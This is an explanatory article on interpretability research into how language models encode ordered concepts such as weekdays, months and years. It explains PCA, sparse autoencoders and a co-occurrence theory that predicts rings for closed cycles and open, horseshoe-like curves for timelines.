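# Cyclic-looking concepts that language models represent as lines, fragments or not at all

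## Lines, rings and curves inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network turns each piece into a long list of numbers, which marks a point in space. Researchers can therefore measure how far the point for "Monday" lies from the point for "Tuesday" and see what shape all seven days make. The days of the week and the months each form roughly a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. For many other concepts that seem likely to form rings, researchers have mostly found a line, a curve whose ends stay apart, or fragments with no overall order. These concepts include the hours of the day, the last two digits of the year, which repeat every century, and the alphabet, which has a fixed order.

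### Activations and how to look at them

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Monday" is typically a single token. Most of today's language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers and hold one list of numbers per token at each layer. This list is called the token's activation, or representation, at that layer. Each layer reads the activation and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. By the middle layers, those numbers encode more than the word itself. For example, in "It was late on Monday", the activation on "Monday" also encodes something about the lateness.

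People can't visualize 4,096 dimensions, so researchers project the points onto fewer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it with the next most spread (PC2), and so on. A plot usually shows two of these components, and it matters which two. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B sentences that named a clock time and then a weekday, for 22 times and all seven days, and recorded the activation on the weekday. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along PC1, while the weekdays formed a ring in the plane of PC2 and PC3. A plot of PC1 against PC2, the usual first choice, would not have shown the ring.

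To use a probe, a researcher picks a quantity, rather than looking for what varies most, and trains a small model, usually a linear one, to read it from the activation. The result again depends on what the researcher looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations did contain the state of the board, but linear probes could read it accurately only when they sorted the stones by whose turn it was instead of by colour.

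Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation during a run and see how the output changes. Steering means shifting the activation along a chosen direction. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the model kept mentioning the bridge. Patching means replacing an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run a model on "Two days from Friday is", copy the activation on "Friday", and paste it over the one on "Monday" in "Two days from Monday is". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the copied activation contains information about the day that the model uses.

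The bridge direction came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool behind much of what follows. An SAE is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where the d's are fixed directions, often many more of them than the activation has numbers, and the z's say how strongly each direction is active. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises every z above zero, so only a handful of directions are active on any one token. Many turn out to have a plain meaning. An early SAE on a small model had a direction for words that begin with "w".

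### The linear representation hypothesis

The simplest shape a concept can take is a single direction. In the word embeddings of the early 2010s, which gave every word one fixed list of numbers, the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so there seemed to be a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of this claim: all pairs like king and queen differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can read the concept, or adding a vector to the activation changes only that concept. For concepts with two values, such as male or female and English or French, Park and colleagues proved that the right rule for measuring lengths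 and angles unifies the three meanings.

A direction suits a concept that has two values or varies by degree, but it suits weekdays badly. Placing Monday to Sunday in order along a line puts Sunday and Monday farthest apart, even though they are neighbours. Two coordinates solve this problem. Giving day number k the position (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) spaces the days evenly around a circle, so every day is the same distance from the day before and the day after.

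Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multi-dimensional features in real models. They separated two claims in the linear representation hypothesis: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such representations. They kept the second claim but dropped the first, allowing features that need two or more dimensions.

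How much this overturned depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the company's earlier definition had combined the two claims, and argued that one-dimensionality was the less important one. He thought it mattered more for most interpretability work that features add up and that scaling a feature makes it more or less intense. A ring can meet both conditions. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish a strong hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). A single ring refutes the strong hypothesis, but hardly anything could refute the weak one, which suggests that it has little content.

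### When two dimensions are really needed

Two numbers do not automatically make a two-dimensional feature. A city's activation may hold a latitude and a longitude, but these could simply be two one-dimensional features that happen to turn up on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues therefore asked whether a feature is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the axes breaks it into simpler parts. They ruled out two ways of breaking up:

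- A feature is separable if it is the sum of two statistically independent features, as latitude and longitude roughly are.
- A feature is a mixture if it is made of features that are never active together, as when each breed of dog has a direction of its own.

Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so the tests measure how closely they do. For separability, the researchers rotated the plane through 1,000 angles and looked for the angle where the two coordinates gave the least information about each other. For the mixture test, they searched for the thin straight band that contained the largest share of the points. A ring does well on both tests because, at any rotation, the horizontal position narrows the vertical position down to two values, and no thin band covers much of a circle.

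### The search of 2024

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues relied on the fact that an SAE with more than two directions available spreads them around a circle. Two directions would be enough to span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, which the penalty on active directions discourages. This spreading occurred in their toy experiment with ten directions, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the same pattern with 4, 8 and 24, each direction active on its own arc. Neighbouring directions point almost the same way, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is close to 1.

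The researchers grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, which removed everything else the activations encoded. Finally, they ran PCA on these reconstructions and looked at the plots.

For GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the researchers took about 25,000 directions from an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 7, sorted them into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three clusters stood out, for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century. Each had its values in order around what looked like a circle, though the circle for the years does not really close. The circles usually showed best in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how intensely the feature was active. The full shape was closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

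For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs, with 65,536 directions each. That was too many for the same clustering method, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each group of directions that was still connected as a cluster. Layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of them and again recognised weekdays and months, this time with seasons among the months, such as "winter" between December and January. They found no ring of years, and nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

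The search found few such shapes, and statistical tests did not add any. When the researchers scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on two measures of irreducibility and combined the scores, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The tests therefore favoured the three clusters that people had picked out, but they ranked other clusters higher in which nobody could identify a clear shape. A second way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th. Engels and colleagues said it was unclear why they had not found more. They may have been unable to interpret what they saw, the shapes may have needed more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may have been few to find.

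Later work suggests that the clustering was probably partly to blame. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took SAE directions already known to belong to colours, weekdays or temperatures and tested which similarity measures would sort them back into the right groups. Cosine similarity failed, while measures of which directions are active together did much better. A search of Llama 3.1 8B using these measures found temperature, colour, political leaning and a previously unknown feature for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. It did not find many new rings. Hue is cyclic, but temperature, political leaning and uncertainty each range between two extremes.

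Researchers also disagree about whether a ring is a single two-dimensional feature or a combination of one-dimensional ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes twelve month-related SAE features, ignores their directions, and recovers geometric structure only from which features are active together. On that view, one-dimensional features can together produce the shape, and a circular plot does not show that the model has an indivisible two-dimensional feature. Below, "ring" refers only to an arrangement of points and does not assume either view.

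### Four outcomes for an ordered concept

Take a concept with twelve values in a fixed order. Its activations can come out in four ways:

- **Ring:** the values run in order around a closed loop, and the twelfth is next to the first.
- **Line:** the values run in order along one direction, and the first and the twelfth are as far apart as any two can be.
- **Open curve:** the values keep their order, but the path bends through several dimensions and its ends do not meet.
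- **No ordered structure:** a value's place in the list says nothing about which other values lie near it.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) turned shapes like these into formulas so that they could be compared. Each formula gives the distance that two values should have if the shape is right. For a ring, this is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle, 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the shorter way round as a fraction of the full cycle. For a semicircle, the simplest open curve, it is 2 sin(πδ/2), where δ is the gap between the two values as a fraction of the full range. For a line, it is this same δ, and for unordered clusters, it is 1 between any two clusters. The researchers then look for the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces each set of distances,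 and compare the errors on held-out data.

Twelve evenly spaced values give the following ideal figures, with distances counted in steps between neighbours.

| Outcome | First to seventh value | First to twelfth value | Share of variance on PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 6 | 11 | 100% and 0% |
| Open curve (semicircle) | 5.3 | 7 | 82% and 18% |
| Ring | 3.9 | 1 | 50% and 50% |
| No ordered structure | 1 | 1 | 9% and 9%, with nine more like them |

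The distance from first to last does not identify a ring by itself, since unordered points give the same distance. The seventh value must also be far from the first. Real activations are messier than any row of the table. Some concepts break into fragments, with a few neighbours side by side and the rest scattered. These concepts count as having no ordered structure overall, even though parts of them are in order.

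Open curves cause the most trouble, partly because they are common. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve of this general type, which it uses to decide where to break the line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) describe the representation of historical years as a smooth one-dimensional curve and that of months as a circle. An open curve can look just like a ring in a two-dimensional plot if it bends so far that its ends nearly touch there, even though they are well separated in a third dimension.

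## How word co-occurrence predicts a ring, and what the prediction needs

Karkada and colleagues trace both the circle of months and the open curve of years to how often two words appear near each other. They prove this for word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models, and then compare the predictions with larger models. The proof for the months uses some linear algebra and one trigonometric formula. Each step relies on a condition that another concept may not meet.

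### From word counts to coordinates

The theory starts from a count of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning, and limited the vocabulary to the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as a pair if they were at most 16 words apart, with weights falling from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for words 16 apart. Their results did not depend strongly on these settings.

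Let P_ij be the share of all these pairs that words i and j make up, and P_i the overall share of word i. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The co-occurrence matrix M* records how far each pair departs from that:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

A pair of words scores 0 if they appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, −1 if a third as often, and −2 if never. No pair can score above 2. For pairs close to chance, M* almost equals the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), which linguists call pointwise mutual information. For pairs that never appear together, however, the logarithm is minus infinity.

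Training a word embedding model pulls the vectors of words that often appear together into similar directions. Karkada had shown in 2025, with other coauthors, that training word2vec, a well-known model of this kind from 2013, comes close to solving a simpler problem: find a vector w_i for every word so that the dot product w_i · w_j matches M*_ij for every pair. (To take a dot product, multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.)

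Linear algebra has a standard solution. An eigenvector of M* is a pattern v, with one number for each word, that the matrix merely rescales: M*v = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, and the two together make up a mode. The whole matrix is a sum over its modes:

M*_ij = λ₁v₁(i)v₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)v₂(j) + …

If no eigenvalue is negative, the right-hand side is the dot product of two word vectors, where word i has the coordinates √λ₁v₁(i), √λ₂v₂(i) and so on. A model with only d numbers per word fits best by keeping the d largest modes.

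If the word vectors have enough dimensions, the shape of the months depends only on the 12 × 12 block of M* that holds the month pairs. The entries of this block are the dot products between month vectors, and they determine the distances, since the squared distance between words i and j is M*_ii + M*_jj − 2M*_ij. Running PCA on the twelve month vectors is therefore equivalent to finding the modes of this block after subtracting the average month.

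### Why a closed cycle produces waves

Karkada and colleagues next assume translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are. January and March then have the same score as June and August. The kernel C gives the score for each distance, so M*_ij = C(distance from i to j).

The months have a closed boundary, which means that distance follows the shorter way round the year, so December is one step from January. This makes the block a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. For the four seasons, the rows would be (C₀, C₁, C₂, C₁), (C₁, C₀, C₁, C₂), (C₂, C₁, C₀, C₁) and (C₁, C₂, C₁, C₀).

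Waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. To see this for the months, take a cosine wave that goes round k times a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) in month j. Multiplying it by row i of the matrix gives the sum of C(j − i) cos(2πkj/12) over all months j. Now count from month i instead, and write a for the number of months from i to j:

sum over a of C(a) cos(2πk(i + a)/12)

The cosine of a sum splits into two parts, cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The sine parts cancel, because three months ahead and three months back have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is

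λ_k cos(2πki/12), where λ_k = sum over a of C(a) cos(2πka/12)

The result is the original wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on the month. The proof relies on the months forming a closed cycle, which makes the same twelve offsets available from every month. On a timeline with two ends, the first value has only later neighbours and the last has only earlier ones, so the sum varies with position and the proof fails. Karkada and colleagues solve that case separately, and their solution is the open curve that years form.

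A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so each k from 1 to 5 gives two equally large modes. The remaining two of the twelve modes are a constant, which disappears when PCA subtracts the average, and a pattern that alternates between plus and minus from month to month.

If the once-a-year wave has the largest eigenvalue, its cosine and sine become the first two principal components. Month i then has coordinates r cos(2πi/12) and r sin(2πi/12), with r = √(λ₁/6), so the months lie on a circle in steps of 30°. The wave with k = 2 gives a circle in another plane, where the months go round twice in steps of 60°, and so on for the others.

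### How much of the shape is the ring

The symmetry guarantees waves, but the kernel decides which of them is largest. For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The "April" in a text about January may be the coming one, last year's, or one further off, so their kernel adds up all of these:

C(x) = sum over all whole numbers n of exp(−|x + 2n|/σ)

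Here the year has length 2, and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. For a cycle with very many values, the nth wave has the squared amplitude

2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

At σ = 0.5, where each occurrence's contribution drops to 37% over three months, the first three waves have variances of about 0.288, 0.092 and 0.043. The once-a-year wave has about three times the variance of the next. The exact formula for twelve values changes these figures only slightly, to 0.298, 0.102 and 0.054.

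Even so, the months do not form a flat ring. At σ = 0.5 the plane of the ring holds 56% of their variance, and however large σ becomes, the share stays below 63%. The twice-a-year wave holds the next largest share, 19%, and bends the ring up at two opposite places and down at two others, like a Pringles crisp. Karkada and colleagues saw this saddle shape in their three-dimensional plots.

A kernel that falls too fast nearly erases the ring. With σ = 0.1, each contribution drops to 19% after one month. The once-a-year wave is still the largest, but its plane holds only 26% of the variance, compared with the 18% that any PCA plane would hold if the twelve months had no order. A ring this weak could easily disappear in noisy data.

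### Five conditions for a ring

The proof and the worked example together need five things:

- The boundary is closed, so that every value has the same set of neighbours.
- Co-occurrence depends on distance only.
- The largest mode goes round the cycle once.
- The embedding has enough dimensions to keep both waves of that mode.
- The signal from the cycle is stronger than the signals from the words' other uses.

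An invented cycle of five values, A to E, shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. M* is 1 for each value with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for values two steps apart. The formula for λ_k gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 for the wave that goes round once and 1 + cos 144° = 0.19 for the wave that goes round twice, so the five values form a ring. The table shows the distances that result from changing one thing at a time.

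| Change to the example | A to B | A to C | A to E | Variance on PC1 and PC2 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 44% and 44% | Ring |
| Open boundary: M* keeps falling by 0.5 per step, to −1 for A and E | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 65% and 18% | Open curve, in order along PC1 |
| Distance no longer decides: only A–B and C–D keep their 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 42% and 31% | Fragments |
| Values two steps apart get the 0.5, neighbours get 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 44% and 44% | Star |
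| All different values get 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 25% and 25% | No order |
| Room for one dimension only | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 100% and 0% | Line folded back on itself |
| A and C share a second use | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 66% and 17% | Two clumps |

The star appears because the largest wave now goes round twice, so each step from one value to the next turns through 144°. Joining the values in alphabetical order then draws a five-pointed star. When all different values get 0.2, every wave is equally large.

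The folded line is the ring seen from the side. With one dimension, only one of the two waves remains, for example the cosine that starts at A, so B lands on top of E, and C on top of D. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than words, so they can't keep every pattern in the vocabulary, and the waves of the months may be left out. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which applies the same theory to concepts arranged in a tree, notes that each added dimension brings in a finer mode of M*. The seasonal pattern enters early because "ski", "beach" and many other words share it, which is also why the ring of months remains when all month–month counts are deleted.

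Those seasonal words also suggest where translation symmetry comes from. Suppose each word has its own time of year, and its frequency rises and falls around that time in a bump of the same shape as every other word's. Karkada and colleagues show that the co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the gap between their times. Requiring the same shape for every word is a strong assumption. If one value of a concept is tied to a few special occasions while the others occur evenly, the gap alone no longer determines co-occurrence.

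The two clumps in the last row appear when the values are split into two groups, A and C in one and B, D and E in the other, and M* is raised by 1 for any two values in the same group and lowered by 1 for any two in different groups. In a calendar, A and C might be month names that are also first names. A word's other uses don't always distort the ring in this way. Karkada and colleagues modeled words that each have a time of year and several yes-or-no attributes, such as being plural. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, they get separate modes, and the ring stays intact in its own plane. An attribute that all twelve months share adds only a constant, which PCA removes. The distortion comes from an attribute that only some of the values have, such as the second meaning of "May".

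These conditions concern word embeddings. Applying them to a large language model requires assuming that its activations keep the geometry of pairwise counts, even though the model also uses word order and context. Karkada and colleagues support this assumption with earlier findings that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. They also found that months and years had roughly the predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. This is good evidence for those two concepts, but there is no proof that the assumption holds in general.

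### The problem of negative eigenvalues

The coordinates √λ v(i) are real numbers only if λ is not negative. In the Wikipedia matrix, roughly half of the eigenvalues are negative. Dot products among a single set of vectors cannot reproduce the modes with negative eigenvalues, because the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative.

In practice, word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and fits the dot products between the two kinds to M*. The neighbour vectors can carry the minus signs of the negative eigenvalues. The word vectors then have coordinates √|λ| v(i), so a strongly negative mode contributes coordinates as large as those of an equally strong positive one. The dot products between word vectors reproduce |M*|, which has the same modes as M* but with every eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value.

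This complicates the prediction, because calculating the month block of |M*| requires the modes of the whole vocabulary, not just the month counts. Karkada and colleagues therefore replaced their assumption with the more realistic one that the positive and negative parts of M* each depend only on distance. In Wikipedia, this holds well for months and years. The month block of |M*| is then also circulant, and the proof still works with the same waves, although their sizes may change.

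For their predictions, they kept using the plain M*, which is much easier to estimate. They say this is why they usually get the overall size of the shape wrong but the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right. The exponential kernel also doesn't fit the diagonal of the matrix, which pairs each month with itself. Adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all eigenvalues equally, so the ring keeps its rank but its share of the variance changes.

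The result for word vectors also assumes a convenient starting point for training. From other starting points, training could end with the word vectors stretched or squeezed along any direction, as long as the neighbour vectors change to compensate. This could flatten the ring into an ellipse, or shrink it until PCA ranks other directions first, but it could not change the order of the months around the loop.

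### Other symmetries, and a test on the months

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to any symmetry group, which is a set of moves that one can combine and undo. For the months, the moves are shifts by any number of months. The counts meet the theory's condition if applying the same move to both words in a pair leaves their M* unchanged.

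Storan and colleagues proved that the coordinates of the words then come from the group's irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each move, so that doing one move after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For the months, these representations are the Fourier waves again, as rotations by 30°, 60°, 90° and so on for each month. For a sphere, they give smooth patterns called spherical harmonics, which Storan and colleagues used to reanalyse a map of the stars found inside language models. In every case, the kernel determines which of the shapes allowed by the group gets the most variance.

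Their analysis of music contains a real star. They counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all chords up or down by the same interval, or turning them upside down, leaves the counts roughly unchanged. Averaging over these moves accounts for 82% of the variance in M*. In the largest plane of the resulting embedding, moving a chord up a semitone rotates it by 150°. C major is therefore almost opposite C-sharp major, and connecting the major chords in semitone order draws a twelve-pointed star. Chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart are only 30° apart, so connecting the same points in order of fifths draws a ring, which musicians call the circle of fifths.

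A star is a ring with its points joined in a different order, so a researcher who joins them in the conventional order may mistake the ring for a tangle. For example, Bach's chorales put chords a fifth apart next to each other far more often than chords a semitone apart, so joining the chords in semitone order could produce a star. A word list could have the same problem if people recite it in one order but use it in another.

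For the months, Storan and colleagues used a smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million words, and removed most uses of "may" as a verb. They averaged M* over all pairs of months at the same distance, and these averages explained 87% of the variance in the individual entries (R² = 0.87). Exact symmetry would also make the eigenvalues come in equal pairs. The first two were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76, so the pairs are recognisable but not equal. A ring with those first two eigenvalues is about 17% longer one way than the other.

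They then rotated each plane to align it with the predicted waves and compared each month's position on the first four components with the prediction. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shuffling the month labels reduced it to 0.35. The typical step between months was 31° in the first plane and 66° in the second, compared with predictions of 30° and 60°.

These scores are good, but Storan and colleagues computed the embeddings directly from M* and estimated the kernel from the same M*. The close match therefore confirms that the month counts are nearly symmetric and that symmetric counts produce waves. It does not test whether a trained language model's representations of months are arranged that way.

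They came closer to such a test with ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The chords in its third layer also formed the circle of fifths, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the prediction, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But they chose the third layer because it showed this structure strongly, and they estimated the kernel from the activations rather than from the music. A stricter test would predict the activations from the co-occurrence counts alone.

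### Rings from words that share space

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at rings, but starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Because of this overlap, when one feature is active, some of its activity spills over onto others. The usual account treats this spillover as noise, which the network limits by spreading the directions apart. This account doesn't explain why December would end up next to January.

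Prieto and colleagues suspected that the usual account had relied too much on artificial features that occur independently of each other. They turned to real text. They cut WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and noted which of 10,000 words appeared in each chunk, ignoring word order and repetition. Such a record is known as a bag of words. They then trained autoencoders, small networks that squeeze the 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers and try to restore them. The restored value for word i is

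ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + sum over other words j of (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here f_i is 1 if the word was present and 0 if not, w_i is the word's direction, b_i is a fixed offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The sum in the middle is the spillover, which does harm when the directions of unrelated words overlap. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same chunk, overlap between their directions helps, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other.

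With m = 1,000, the directions of the month names formed a ring in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. No two months' directions were at right angles, but a purely linear decoder still recovered which months were present, with an R² of 0.98. The weekdays also formed a ring when Prieto and colleagues used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The months formed one too in a two-layer transformer that they trained to list all the words so far in its input.

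The ring depended on the autoencoder having few dimensions. In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, like months, and varied the number of dimensions, m. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a ring. From six dimensions on, it placed them in opposite pairs and used ReLU to remove the interference between them. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the cycle disappeared. The months in real text also lost their order as m grew, and did so at a smaller m than the first ten Roman numerals.

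This seems to conflict with the condition that an embedding needs enough dimensions. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, extra dimensions only bring the dot products closer to M*, and the ring stays. The results differ because word2vec is trained to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves, while an autoencoder only has to reconstruct which words were present, and can stop using the correlations once it has enough dimensions for every word. A large language model's training doesn't exactly match either task, so we can't tell from these theories whether more dimensions would preserve its rings or remove them.

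Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, should favour the ring. Storing each of d features in its own direction of length about 1 takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting all of them onto m shared dimensions takes only m, which is smaller. The penalty therefore pushes a network towards the shared patterns in its data, including the cycle of the months. Their published comparisons show this effect for clusters of related words, which had become weak at m = 800 until weight decay brought them back. They do not show the same comparison for rings, so the case that weight decay helps rings rests mainly on the argument.

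Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than chance. The network still arranged the numbers on circles, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. It got 94% of the answers right when the researchers removed everything except these circles from the number embeddings, but only 3% when they removed just the circles. A concept that fails the co-occurrence conditions could therefore still form a ring if a model has to calculate with it often enough.

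## Years: an open curve that can look like a ring

The theory predicts an open curve for years because they fail the first condition for a ring, the closed boundary. Any list of years has a first and a last entry. A ring of the 20th century would put 1999 next to 1900, but Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years in Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, so 1999 appears more often with 1998 and 2000. Years can still seem cyclic because their names repeat. The last digit returns every ten years and the last two return every hundred, and people say "the twenties" without naming the century. Engels and colleagues also described GPT-2's representation of the 20th century as circular.

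### Waves on a line with two ends

Take the years 1700 to 2020 and place them on a scale from x = −1 to x = 1. The year 1860 is then at 0, and one unit is 160 years. The kernel is exp(−|x − y|/σ), without the extra terms that the months needed for last year's April and next year's. (Wikipedia's M* is negative for distant years, so Karkada and colleagues added a constant before fitting this curve. PCA removes the constant again.)

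With so many closely spaced values, an integral can stand in for the sum over years. A mode is then a function φ that the kernel merely rescales:

integral over y from −1 to 1 of exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) = λφ(x)

Call the left-hand side u(x). Differentiating an exponential twice gives back the same exponential divided by σ², apart from a correction at the sharp peak where x = y. This leads to u − σ²u″ = 2σφ. Since u = λφ, the equation becomes

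φ″ = −k²φ, where λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Its solutions are sines and cosines, so the modes of a timeline are also waves. The formula for their size is the same as for the closed cycle, with k in place of πn, and only the permitted values of k differ.

On a closed cycle, a wave has to meet itself after one trip round, so it must fit in a whole number of times. On a timeline, the ends determine k. At x = 1, every other year is earlier, so a small step to the right would weaken all the co-occurrences at the same rate. The slope of u at that end must therefore be −u/σ, and the slope at the other end is the mirror image. Putting a sine wave into this requirement gives

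tan k = −σk

For cosine waves, PCA's subtraction of the average shifts the wave by a constant, and the requirement becomes

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)

Karkada and colleagues call these equations the quantization condition. At σ = 0.5, which here means co-occurrence drops to 37% over 80 years, the first sine has k ≈ 2.29 and the first cosine has k ≈ 3.47. Both values satisfy their equations, since tan 2.289 and −0.5 × 2.289 are both about −1.14, and both sides of the cosine equation are about 0.35.

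The table compares the resulting components with those of the months at the same σ.

| Component | k for years | Waves from 1700 to 2020 | Share of variance, years | Waves per year, months | Share of variance, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 2.29 | 0.73 | 35% | 1 | 28% |
| PC2 | 3.47 | 1.11 | 20% | 1 | 28% |
| PC3 | 5.09 | 1.62 | 11% | 2 | 10% |
| PC4 | 6.48 | 2.06 | 7% | 2 | 10% |

On a timeline, every wave has its own frequency and size, so no two waves can form a circle as the months' matching pairs do.

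### A horseshoe with a gap

For σ = 0.5, plotting PC1 horizontally and PC2 vertically gives a horseshoe that opens downwards. The year 1860 is at the top centre, with earlier years down the left side and later years down the right. The sides are farthest apart at about 1750 and 1970, then curve inwards because the first sine wave has passed its peak. They end at 1700 and 2020, where the gap between them is 75% of the horseshoe's greatest width.

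The size of the gap depends on σ. If co-occurrence drops to 37% within 16 years instead of 80 (σ = 0.1), the gap shrinks to 28% of the width, and PC1 has only 8% more variance than PC2. With some noise and a few hundred dots, a reader could easily mistake this for a ring. The curve is clearly open along PC3, where 1700 and 2020 are more than 1.5 times as far apart as along PC1. The gap never closes, because the first k stays below π for every σ above zero.

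This probably explains the "circular" years in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues plotted the second and third components because the first captured intensity. Those two would then be the first two waves along the timeline, which form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. PCA produces this shape from many kinds of ordered data.

The curl also doesn't mean that 1750 or 1970 is special, because under the theory the curve starts and ends wherever the researcher cuts the list. Karkada and colleagues report that the shape stayed much the same whichever start and end years they chose. If the representation repeated every century, the curve for a list of three centuries would go round three times.

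### Lissajous curves and ripples

The horseshoe belongs to a family of shapes named after the 19th-century physicist Jules Lissajous. A Lissajous curve is the path of a point that swings from side to side at one frequency and up and down at another:

across = A sin(at), up = B sin(bt + δ)

Karkada and colleagues predict that years will lie on a Lissajous curve in a plot of any two principal components, with frequencies and amplitudes that follow from the kernel. If the two frequencies are equal, the curve can be a circle, as it is for the months.

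This tests the theory in many more ways than a single plot of PC1 against PC2. PC1 and PC3 are both sine waves, so a plot of PC1 against PC3 should look the same when rotated by 180 degrees. PC2 and PC4 are both cosine waves, which have equal values at equal distances from the middle, so plotting them against each other should fold the timeline in half at 1860 and put 1760 on top of 1960. A researcher who saw only that plot might conclude that the model does not distinguish the two centuries, although PC1 separates them clearly.

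The components also get smaller as their waves get faster, so the first two set the overall shape and the later ones add finer and finer bends. Karkada and colleagues use this to explain the "ripples" that Anthropic's researchers noticed along the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At σ = 0.5, the components after the fourth still hold more than a quarter of the variance. They also separate neighbouring years where the slow waves are flat. Around 1970, for example, PC1 barely changes from one year to the next.

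### Wikipedia, Gemma and two kinds of distortion

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings from Wikipedia for the years 1700 to 2020. They estimated σ from the counts and did not fit any parameters to the embeddings. The years followed the predicted Lissajous curves in several pairs of components. They also gave the language model Gemma 2 2B the prompt "In the year 1776", with a version for each year, and recorded the activation on the last token. These activations also formed an open curve of the predicted kind. The comparison uses plots, which show that the shape is right but not how large the remaining errors are.

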